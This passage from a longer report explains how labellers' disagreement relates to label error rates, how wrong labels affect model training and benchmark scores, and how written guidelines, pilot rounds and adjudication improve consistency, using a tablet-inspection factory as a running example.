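Managers usually care less about agreement than about how many labels are wrong. Under strong assumptions, one can be calculated from the other. Suppose every photograph has one right answer, each inspector is wrong with the same probability e, and their mistakes are independent. With only two labels to choose from, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

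agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For an agreement of 0.85, that is (1 − √0.70) / 2 = 0.082, or about 8% wrong labels each. (The equation has a second solution, 92%, which fits the data equally well but is absurd for trained inspectors.)

It is easy to see where the 8% comes from. Each of the 30 disagreements contains exactly one wrong label, which makes 15 per inspector on average, or 7.5% of the photographs. The rest comes from photographs that both inspectors get wrong. So, whether or not the mistakes are independent:

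average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of cases both get wrong

The labels show how often the two labellers disagree, but not how often both are wrong. If we assume that each has an error rate of 8.2% and that their errors are independent, we can guess that both are wrong on 0.082², or less than 1%, of the photographs.

That guess is badly wrong if the inspectors miss the same defects. Suppose both overlook hairline cracks, and 20 of the 150 photographs they both accepted show one. Agreement is still 85% and kappa is still 0.48, but the average error rate is 7.5% + 10% = 17.5%, more than double the estimate.

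The inspectors can make the same errors without sharing a misconception if some photographs are harder than others. Suppose 40 photographs are so blurred that each inspector has a 50% chance of mislabelling them, and 160 are clear enough that each errs on about 3%. The inspectors would disagree on about 30 photographs, as before, but their average error rate would be nearly 13%, since both would be wrong on about ten of the blurred ones. Models such as Dawid–Skene, which estimate a separate error rate for each labeller, are also vulnerable to shared errors in their standard form.

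The 8% is therefore close to the lowest possible figure. To get a more accurate one, the company would have to re-examine some of the photographs on which its inspectors agreed, which few people think to do.

### Splitting disagreement into its parts

Kappa also lumps together disagreements that call for different remedies. In April 2026, Chew, Eckman and colleagues published *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a statistical framework that separates them. It models the chance that a labeller gets a case right as depending on several parts:

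- an item part, for cases that are hard for everyone;
- a labeller part, for lasting tendencies such as carelessness or strictness, roughly the level noise of the tablet scores;
- a trial part, roughly occasion noise;
- a relational part, for stable differences in how particular people read particular cases, roughly pattern noise.

The framework also raises the question of what the labels are meant to capture. In some tasks, all labellers are trying to find the same correct answer. In others, such as judging whether a remark is offensive, labellers may reach different but defensible answers, so the team may want to keep the information in the relational part.

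Chew and colleagues tested the framework on data from a language task, using three definitions of failure. Four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. The table gives the spread of each part as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale, where 0.7 means an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of an error.

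| What counts as a failure | Item | Labeller | Trial | Judge | Labeller–judge pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Labeller later rejects own label | 0.05 | 1.19 | – | – | – |
| A judge rejects the label | 0.97 | 0.13 | – | 1.08 | 0.48 |

When errors are measured against the consensus, the difficulty of the items matters most. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the labelling patterns themselves. When errors are measured against labellers' own later judgement, differences between labellers matter most and item difficulty matters little. Labellers were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that they were content with their own reading even when others disagreed.

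The bottom row is meant to show which kind of truth a task has. One shared truth is a reasonable assumption if the item part is much larger than the others, while individual truths fit better if differences between people and between pairs dominate. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to individual truths, but the evidence seems weaker than that conclusion suggests. The item part is nearly as large as the judge part, and the judge part may only mean that some people approve labels more readily. The pair part is the most direct sign of different readings, but it is the second smallest in the row, and the 16 pairs include the four in which people judged their own labels. The researchers also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut. Everything the analysis shows about people is also based on only four of them.

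The framework is still useful for planning. A company with several labels per case can separate the item part from the labeller part without repeats, but it needs repeats to isolate the trial part. If the item part is the largest, Chew and colleagues advise spending on clearer items and instructions. With three inspectors, the tablet maker could identify which photographs cause trouble, but could only roughly estimate how much inspectors in general differ.

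### When each case has only one label

Many organisations have years of expert decisions on file but cannot calculate kappa, because only one expert decided each case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) found an indirect way to estimate where the experts would have agreed.

One way to measure agreement starts with training a model to predict the expert's decision from the recorded facts of the case. Suppose experts opened an investigation in at least 95% of the cases where the model was at least 95% sure they would. If cases reach experts at random, different experts must be deciding similar cases in the same way. But if the model cannot predict the decision, the experts may be inconsistent, or the model may just be poor.

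Cases rarely reach experts at random, however. If one person works every night shift, the model may make confident predictions about night-time cases only because it has learned that person's habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past cases counted slightly more in training, a quantity called influence. They treat a confident prediction as evidence of agreement only if the influence is spread over several experts and is mostly in the same direction, or if no expert has noticeable influence.

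They applied this to 46,544 calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a worker decides whether each call needs an investigation. The county's existing model predicted whether authorities would later remove the child from the home, so it missed at-risk children who could be protected by other help. The researchers trained a new model on the workers' decisions where they inferred that those decisions were consistent, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. The new model was better at identifying calls where investigators confirmed the allegations or offered the family services, and about as good at predicting removals. This shows that the inferred consistency was useful, but not directly that the workers would have agreed, because no second worker had assessed the same calls.

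Simulations showed how the method can fail. The researchers took hospital emergency records and invented 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. They scored the models from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for ranking every patient correctly. With experts who were reliable on some kinds of patient and poor on others, adding their consistent decisions raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86. When all 20 experts turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.60, because the experts were perfectly consistent about women and the model learned their prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that it is impossible to tell from the decisions alone whether experts share knowledge or an error.

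The tablet maker probably can't use the method, because a few hundred photographs are unlikely to support a model that predicts inspectors' decisions well enough. Having two inspectors label the same 100 photographs would be simpler.

### Checking whether the labels are right

Labellers can agree on a wrong label because they all misread the instructions in the same way, or because the instructions ask for the wrong thing. Harvey and colleagues borrow from measurement theory in the social sciences, which separates reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Agreement between labellers is one kind of reliability. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement did not show that the labels were correct, but pursued it anyway because outsiders expected a high figure.

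Repeated items measure another kind of reliability, which is how consistent each inspector is with their own earlier labels. The tablet maker could slip 40 of the 200 photographs into a later batch without telling the inspectors. If A's answers stay the same but differ from B's, a rule may help. Nobody has established how long to wait between the two rounds, and 40 repeats give only a rough figure. If A matched 36 of the earlier labels, the rate would be 90%, with a confidence interval of about 76% to 97%. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting labellers mark a case as impossible to label, which separates bad photographs from unclear instructions.

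To check validity, most of the interviewees looked over some of the finished labels, but none wrote up the results. A more demanding check is whether the guideline's categories cover everything the company means by a defect. One interviewee asked people who knew the underlying theory to rate each category for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory. The tablet maker could ask its quality manager and a pharmacist to do the same, and might learn that "visible damage" leaves out a change of colour that signals a chemical fault.

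The company can also compare its labels with another measurement of the same thing, such as a laboratory test of whether the tablets crumble. Or it can check whether the labels depend on things they shouldn't. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that a model could predict who had written particular examples in widely used language datasets, so the data captured the writers' habits as well as the language skill it was meant to test. In the factory, it would be a similar warning if the rejection rate rose every Friday afternoon while the tablets stayed the same.

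Later outcomes are the most persuasive check on labels where they exist, but they need to measure the same thing as the label. Catanzariti (2025), also cited by Harvey and colleagues, studied a project in which people labelled the emotions on faces from moment to moment. The managers judged these labels by whether a model could predict something much broader, such as whether a person was generally sad. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a more harmful mismatch, in which a health programme used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients in the US often incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so a model trained on cost could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

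An expert's decision may also determine whether an outcome is recorded at all. The hotline records show what happened to a family only if a worker opened an investigation. The tablet maker has the same problem, because customers can complain only about tablets that the inspectors accepted. Complaints might eventually expose the hairline cracks that everyone overlooked, but they will never show that an inspector rejected a good tablet. To find that kind of error, the company would have to send some of its rejected tablets to the laboratory.

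## What inconsistent labels do to training and to test scores

Suppose the tablet maker trains a model on its inspectors' labels, about 8% of which are wrong. The harm depends largely on which photographs are mislabelled and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random flips, blurred boundaries and private rules

If the inspectors press the wrong key 8% of the time, whatever the photograph, 92% of the photographs of plainly chipped tablets will still be labelled "defect". A model that predicts the more common label for each kind of photograph will learn the right rule, though it may give a chipped tablet only a 92% chance of being defective. With two labels, the model can still learn the rule until half the labels are wrong, and with more labels the limit can be higher. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, show that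 with c possible labels and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, an ideal classifier stays accurate until a share (c − 1)/c of the labels is wrong, which is 90% for ten labels. If each label is always mistaken for the same wrong one, the limit can be as low as 50%.

Real inspectors disagree mostly about borderline defects, such as faint specks and short scratches, and rarely mislabel a tablet that is broken in two. Their labels for borderline tablets may be little better than random, which makes it hard for a model to learn where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls. The model also exaggerates any tendency to favour one label. If inspectors accept 60% of specked tablets, a model that always gives the more likely answer accepts all of them.

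A third possibility is that one inspector follows a different rule from the others. Say inspector C rejects every stained tablet, while A and B accept them. If the three share the photographs equally, a third of the stained tablets are labelled "defect", and the model learns to accept stains, but with less confidence. If C works on the production line where most stains occur, C labels most of the stained tablets and the model learns to reject them. If C labels photographs taken at night under a different lamp, the model may learn to reject stains only in that lighting, because it can use the lighting to predict who labelled the photograph.

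Oyen and colleagues tested which wrong labels do the most damage by training a small network on artificial data with up to ten classes. Flipping the labels of the clearest cases, far from any boundary between classes, did the most harm and lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. Such flips can create a new boundary in the wrong place, whereas flips near the true boundary mostly blur it. People rarely mislabel clear cases by chance, so such damage in practice probably comes from a mistaken rule. The effect may be smaller on real data. In tests on ordinary photographs, accuracy was often similar whether the flips depended on a photograph's content or only on its class.

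### Ng's argument for small datasets

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Data-Centric AI Development* (2020) that consistent labels matter most when data are scarce. With a million examples, an algorithm can average over the inconsistencies, and relabelling everything would be hard anyway. With 1,000 examples, Ng first makes sure the labels are consistent.

Ng's example is a factory that must decide whether a scratch is long enough to count as a defect. Suppose scratch lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mm and every labeller rejects scratches longer than 3 mm. The cut-off then lies between the longest accepted scratch and the shortest rejected one. With 100 labelled scratches, the gap between those two averages about 0.2 mm, and a model that puts its cut-off in the middle of that gap misjudges about 0.5% of new scratches. With 1,000 labelled scratches, both figures are ten times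 smaller. The error falls as 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples.

Now suppose there are many labellers, whose personal cut-offs lie anywhere from 1 to 5 mm. Accepted and rejected scratches then overlap in length, so the model has to estimate the length at which rejections begin to outnumber acceptances, much as a pollster estimates a share of the vote. The uncertainty in such an estimate falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many examples. With consistent labels, it takes only ten times as many. Ng gives both rates.

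### When the faster rate survives

Learning theory supports Ng on the scratches but not on every kind of inconsistency. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) shows that the rate depends on how close the labels come to a coin toss. Let p(x) be the probability that a case with features x gets the label "defect", and let h be the smallest value of |2p(x) − 1| over all cases. If the labels are perfectly consistent, p(x) is always 0 or 1, and h is 1. If some cases are equally likely to get either label, h is 0. Flipping consistent labels at random with probability e gives h = 1 − 2e.

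What the theory bounds is the excess error, meaning how much more often the model disagrees with new labels than the best possible rule would. For a family of models with complexity V, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the worst-case excess error is of the order of:

V / (m × h), provided that h is greater than √(V/m), and √(V/m) otherwise

So as long as h stays away from zero, the error still falls roughly as 1/m. Random flips only multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.2 when 8% of labels are wrong, 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%.

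Ng's scratches are different because p(x) climbs steadily with length and passes through 0.5, which makes h zero. Even here, 1/√m is the worst case. Massart and Nédélec quote a formula by Alexandre Tsybakov for rates between 1/m and 1/√m, and for a steady climb it gives about 1/m^(2/3). Ten times as many examples would then reduce the excess error by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for consistent labels and 3.2 in the worst case.

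A company with only a few inspectors may do better still. Suppose the tablet maker's three inspectors reject scratches longer than 2, 3 and 5 mm respectively, always apply their own cut-offs consistently, and label a third of the photographs each. The share of rejections jumps from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3 to 1 as the scratches get longer, and is never near a half. So h is 1/3, the fast rate still holds, and the model learns the middle inspector's cut-off of 3 mm, though it needs roughly three times as many examples. Real inspectors are less consistent. Their occasion noise smooths out the jumps, and if the cut-offs are close together, the share may again pass gradually through a half.

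The fast rate also requires that the best possible rule be one the model can learn, as *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) states. If the inspectors judge a scratch by its depth and the model is given only its length, the guarantee no longer applies.

Pooling data from several places can also bring the slow rate back. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies a learner that must do well on each of k data sources, such as k factories, which share the same best rule but have noisy labels. The learner has to check that its rule is good enough at every factory, and distinguishing a small excess error ε from ordinary noise takes on the order of 1/ε² examples per factory. Learning each factory separately avoids this requirement but gives up the benefit of pooling.

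All these rates describe how fast a model approaches the best rule for predicting the labels, whether or not those labels are correct. A mistake that every inspector makes, such as overlooking hairline cracks, leaves h at 1, so the model learns it at the fast rate.

### How much noise real training sets tolerate

Networks trained on large datasets can remain accurate even when many of the labels are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised 91% of the test digits.

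That result is less reassuring for a small company than it sounds. Rolnick and colleagues added the noise on top of the correct labels, whereas in a fixed collection of photographs every wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct labels did more damage than adding wrong ones. The network also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

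An experiment from November 2026 is closer to a small company's situation. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, adapted a small pre-trained language model to tasks such as choosing which department should handle a customer's message. They replaced some of the labels on the 2,818 training examples with wrong ones, either picked at random or always the answer that the model was most likely to confuse with the right one. The 1,065 test examples kept their original labels.

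| Training labels | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,818 | 86.9% |
| 10% wrong at random | 2,818 | 86.7% |
| 20% wrong at random | 2,818 | 83.5% |
| 40% wrong at random | 2,818 | 78.1% |
| 20% replaced with the likeliest confusion | 2,818 | 79.4% |
| Original | 1,413 | 85.4% |
| 20% wrong at random | 1,413 | 79.7% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, mistakes that always went to the same wrong answer lowered the test score more than twice as much as random ones. Random mistakes lowered it by nearly 6 points in the smaller training set, compared with 3.4 in the full set, which fits Ng's argument. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random mistakes was only as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled examples, and with 20% systematic mistakes, about 450. This is a larger loss than the theory's factor of 1.7 would suggest.

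These figures are rough because each noisy condition was run only once. The result for 10% random mistakes is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. A language model wrote the examples and their original labels, and Khan and Misri stress that human labellers make different mistakes from the simulated ones.

Wrong labels also affected the model's confidence. With the original labels, its average confidence was about 7 points above its accuracy, but with 20% random mistakes it was 12 points below its accuracy. If the tablet maker used a model trained on noisy labels and sent every photograph with a low-confidence prediction to an inspector, it might send far more than necessary.

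Pre-training seems to make models less sensitive to wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, a simple classifier that counted words and fragments of words lost about 7 points, twice as much as the language model trained on the same labels. How a company adapts a pre-trained model may matter too. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong, methods that adjust only a small part of a model generally held up better than retraining the whole model, and attributed this to the smaller part's limited capacity to memorise mistakes.

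### What wrong test labels do to a score

A test set has no such averaging to protect it, since each wrong label miscounts one prediction. Suppose there are two labels, a model's true accuracy is a, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the wrong labels have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. Then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 8% of labels wrong, a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8%. The first term covers cases where the model and the label are both right. The second covers cases where both are wrong, which count as correct because two wrong answers always match when there are only two labels to choose from. A model with a true accuracy of 97% scores 89.5%, and a perfect one scores 92%.

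The better model still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, because the formula multiplies every difference by 1 − 2e. A smaller lead is harder to detect. The company has 40 test photographs. If the two models disagree on 4% of photographs, it would need about 780 with correct labels to have an 80% chance of confirming that one model is better, at the usual 5% significance level. With 8% of the labels wrong, it would need about 1,100.

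If the company knows e, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). This works only if the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's mistakes, and they often aren't. Suppose 8% of the test photographs show hairline cracks that all the inspectors accepted. Model X catches all these cracks but is wrong about a different 3% of the photographs, so its true accuracy is 97%. Model Y misses all the cracks and is wrong about another 2%, so its true accuracy is 90%. Measured against the inspectors' labels, X scores 89% and Y scores 98%, so the company would choose the worse model. It would be quite likely to have a model like Y because the same inspectors labelled the training photographs.

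### Beating human agreement without being better

Inconsistent labels can let a model outscore people on a test without being better at the task, although developers sometimes treat a higher score as proof that it is better. Ng gives an example from speech transcription, where some people write a hesitation as "um" and others as "erm". If transcribers write "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, two chosen at random will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always writes "um" will agree with a randomly chosen transcriber 70% of the time. The model therefore scores 12 percentage points higher than people do, even though it recognises speech no better.

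The advantage can also hide real mistakes. If one word in ten is a hesitation, always writing "um" adds 1.2 points to the model's overall score, so the model could get noticeably more of the other words wrong than people do and still appear to match them. The tablet maker's specks could have the same effect. If its inspectors reject specked tablets 30% of the time, a model that accepts every specked tablet will agree with an inspector more often than another inspector does, whether or not specks matter.

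Tests of current models have a related problem when they accept only one wording of an answer. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports on four models that answered questions about images. On one dataset, a text-only judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. Counting those answers as correct raised the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The ranking hardly changed, as neighbouring models swapped places only twice across all the datasets. The greater harm is to developers who study a model's errors to decide what to improve, because many of those errors are acceptable answers.

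### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

The audit by Northcutt and colleagues, which found that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong, was the first systematic study of the problem across many well-known test sets. It used confident learning, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. For each flagged example they checked, crowd workers chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of five workers chose the original alone. On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong.

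| Test set | Content | Examples | Wrong labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 50.4 million | 10.12% |
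| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |

Just under half of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the check had a clear replacement. For the rest, the workers thought both labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree.

The figures are also too low, because the crowd workers saw only examples that the algorithm had flagged. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the algorithm had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of those 1,000. That would put the total for ImageNet at nearly 20%. But most of the problem images in the unflagged group showed two of the named objects, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that was plainly worse than the alternative.

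Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the ranking on only the images with a clear replacement label nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. They suggest that larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. They also removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate a test set with a higher share of errors. When that share rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50.

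The image selection method may have caused part of this reversal. A ResNet-50 model suggested the labels, and an image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the suggested label. This favours models whose predictions are similar to ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. The CIFAR-10 result has the same weakness, because a VGG network suggested the labels and its reversal was between two VGG networks.

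### What later audits found

Later work confirms that ImageNet has more wrong labels than the crowd workers found, but the number remains uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two projects in which people relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of the images according to one project and 15.7% according to the other. For 14% of the images, the projects disagree about whether the original label is right.

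Guo also found that wrong labels are concentrated among the images that models misclassify. All 66 classifiers in one group misclassified the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. Developers often build harder tests from the examples that current models fail, so they also collect label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. But correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point and moved the top ten models by two places at most.

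Rankings are less stable where errors are more common. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which a system must turn a plain-English question into a database query. It found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one test and 62.8% in another, counting ambiguous questions as errors. In one example, the query labelled as correct gave a latitude and longitude in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected a sample of 100 examples, the 16 systems they compared moved by up to nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain these changes in rank, even with such a small sample, because before correction the sample ranked the systems much as the full set of 1,534 examples did.

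*SALUS* (2026), a separate audit, estimates that 37% of the examples in that full set have errors. It also compares how the systems rank on this public set and on a hidden test set. If the hidden set were clean, systems with nearly equal public scores should often swap ranks on it. They kept their order more often than expected, which suggests that the hidden set contains similar errors and gives higher scores for the same habits.

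## Written rules, pilot rounds and adjudication

The tablet maker's inspectors still work from a single sentence, which defines a defect as visible damage that a customer should not receive. The usual remedy is for experts to write detailed rules, test them on a small batch, revise them, and then settle any remaining disputes by hand.

| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the guideline | The purpose of the labels, professional standards, known hard cases | Written rules with examples |
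| Label a pilot batch | The draft and a small set of cases | Several independent labels per case |
| Sort the disagreements | Cases with conflicting labels, and the labellers' reasons | A list of causes |
| Rewrite and repeat | The causes that a rule can fix | A revised guideline and a new agreement figure |
| Test new labellers | The finished guideline and people who did not write it | Evidence that others can apply it |
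| Adjudicate | Disputes left after full labelling | One reference label per case |

### Drafting the guideline

At Google Health, where Freeman and colleagues held their twelve interviews, an engineer and a clinical specialist typically designed each labelling task together. The specialist knew how doctors reach a diagnosis, and the engineer knew what the training data had to include. Clinical habits can conflict with those data requirements. A doctor whose patient has one severe condition and one minor one will mostly act on the severe one, and some labellers likewise focused on the severe condition in an image. A model trained on such labels may be poor at finding mild disease, so the guideline had to require labels for both conditions.

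The wording of the question also affects the labels. One specialist told the interviewers that asking how confident a doctor is that a condition "may be present" could add unpredictable noise. If the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, asking whether the doctor can rule the condition out is better. Another team asked about 11 separate features of the optic nerve before asking for the overall risk of glaucoma, so that doctors would not rely on a first impression. The tablet maker could ask about chips, cracks, specks and stains before asking for "defect" or "accept". The separate answers would also show where two inspectors disagree.

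The guidelines ranged from two to 87 pages and used example images to illustrate the possible answers. But a rule that is easy to apply can still produce wrong labels. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counted as fresh only if one image showed the spot before the impact and another showed it afterwards. Anyone can check this in the archive, but the rule probably misclassified some fresh craters because nobody had photographed the spot early enough. Similarly, if the tablet maker counts a speck as a defect only if it is wider than half a millimetre, its inspectors may agree very well while passing small specks of metal.

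There is good experimental evidence that detailed rules raise agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
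| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own view, which suggests that they were giving their own view too. The tablet maker's one sentence is a similarly short definition. A longer guideline may help less in a factory, since people's views differ less on chipped tablets than on hate speech. The experiment also shows only that people can apply a written rule consistently, not that the rule is a good one.

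Some faults in a draft are visible before anyone uses it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model that Thomson Reuters developed with a focus on legal, tax and journalistic work, recommends checking every draft against a list of eight common flaws. These include ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases and knowledge that the writer wrongly assumes labellers to have. The list comes from Ruan and colleagues (2024), who found at least one of the flaws in 77% of the guidelines they examined, all from research in which people evaluate language software. In the procedure *Thomson* describes, a language model writes the first draft, a person revises it, and a language model then checks the revision for remaining flaws. This takes very little expert time, but it cannot reveal that two inspectors mean different things by "scratch". The procedure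 leaves such differences to the pilot.

### Labelling a pilot batch

In the pilot, several experts label the same small batch without seeing one another's answers. A pathology programme manager told Freeman and colleagues about a project that skipped this step. After the labelling was finished, the team found that half the labellers had read a question one way and half the other. "At least half of our data set was useless," the manager said. Chen and colleagues call skipping the pilot the most common cause of low agreement, though they give no figures.

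They also advise filling the batch with varied and difficult cases. Most of 50 tablets picked at random will be plainly good, and the inspectors will learn nothing from agreeing about them. But agreement on a difficult batch will be lower than on ordinary production, as it was for the breast biopsies that researchers selected for difficulty. To find out how its inspectors do on an ordinary day, the company needs a second batch chosen at random.

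The experts' specialties matter too. Chen and colleagues warn that a cardiologist cannot replace a radiologist, and that a tax specialist may be of little use on securities law. A team that ignores this may spend its pilot round finding out that a labeller doesn't know the subject.

Labellers should write down their reasons while they work, because they may not remember them a week later. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, two experts recorded where in the agent's log they had found the evidence for each label and added a short explanation. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, requires fewer explanations. Two raters first score the same ten answers, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3. They must justify only the highest and lowest scores, and they discuss any pair of scores that differ by two points or more. This saves time, but raters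 who give the same answer a 1 and a 2 don't have to explain their scores, and unclear rules probably cause many differences of that size.

### Sorting the disagreements and rewriting the rule

The team then reviews the conflicting labels to find the cause of each. Suppose that of the tablet maker's 30 disputed photographs, 14 show specks, 6 show short scratches, 6 have glare and 4 were mislabelled through inattention. New rules can help with the specks and scratches. Fixing the glare requires a better lamp, and no wording of the rules will prevent lapses of attention.

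Medical disagreements also have mixed causes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared two sets of grades for diabetic eye disease, one from the majority of three ophthalmologists and the other from a panel of three retina specialists. The two sets differed on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist assigned a likely reason to each. The most common reason, given for 69 photographs, was that someone had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 differences were over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and 30 were over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a small bleed. Example pictures might help graders recognise artefacts, and a sharper definition might help them tell microaneurysms from bleeds, but a second look would do more than a new rule for a doctor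 who overlooked a microaneurysm. Assigning a cause is also a kind of labelling, so a second specialist might have sorted the photographs differently.

Sometimes the set of labels is the problem. One team in Freeman and colleagues' study gave doctors only two labels for a condition, "present" and "absent". The doctors were very uncomfortable choosing between them from a single image, so the team switched to a graded scale from "none" to "likely". A graded scale lets labellers express doubt, but it also gives them more boundaries to disagree about.

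After rewriting the guideline, the team runs another pilot. The inspectors should get new photographs, because they will remember what they decided about the old ones. A programme manager in dermatology described the full cycle to Freeman and colleagues. The team calculates Krippendorff's alpha on a small pilot. If alpha is below the target, it asks the labellers how they read the most disputed cases, changes the guideline and tries again with the same number of questions. Once alpha reaches the target, the guideline is final. Freeman and colleagues point out that these teams treated low agreement as a fault in the guideline and did not look for bad labellers to remove.

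The weakness of this cycle is that a team can pass by luck if it repeats pilots until one meets the target. Suppose two inspectors would agree on 80% of photographs in the long run, the target is 85%, and each pilot has 50 photographs. They need 43 matching labels to pass, which they would get by chance in 19% of rounds. Over four rounds, they would have a 57% chance of passing at least once, even if rewriting the rules did nothing to improve agreement. To avoid this, the team could finish by testing agreement on a larger batch of new cases and report the result whether or not it meets the target.

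*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the number of revisions in advance. Two people answered three questions about each of 120 records of AI agents at work. On one question, they agreed for only 65.0% of the records. After they met once, revised the guideline and judged that question again, agreement rose to 74.2%, or 11 more records. Kappa was still only 0.31, partly because both people answered "yes" most of the time. The two rounds apparently covered the same records, so some of the gain may have come from the meeting itself, and a new labeller who had only the guideline would not share that part. The two people still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 records, which they adjudicated in a further meeting.

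### Testing people who did not write the rules

People who have argued over a guideline for weeks know what it means even where the text is unclear, so an organisation can test the text by giving it to someone new. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, did this after experts had revised the guideline and two labellers had repeated the pilot until their agreement was stable. Two people who had taken no part in writing the guideline then labelled 30 random cases. Their agreement was 0.9 on one scale and 0.78 on the other, compared with weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. With only 30 cases the figures are rough, but they suggest that the rules did not depend on knowledge shared only by the people who developed them. The tablet maker could run the same test with an inspector from another production line.

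The teams in Freeman and colleagues' study tested every new labeller. Some used a comprehension test, a short quiz on the guideline, and all used an application test, in which the labeller worked through a small set of cases with known answers. Afterwards the labeller saw each mistake with the correct answer and an explanation, and repeated the test until the score was 100%. Labellers who fell below the required accuracy often received more training and a test on different cases, and the teams generally did not use people who failed repeatedly. Different cases matter because a labeller who repeats the same test may score 100% by remembering the answers.

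The quizzes were partly aimed at the most distinguished labellers. A clinical specialist said that some highly trained doctors assume they know the condition and don't read the guideline. The best labeller on that specialist's project was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. This is only one case, but a plausible explanation is that someone with less expertise has a reason to follow the written rule, while an expert can rely on habits that worked in the clinic.

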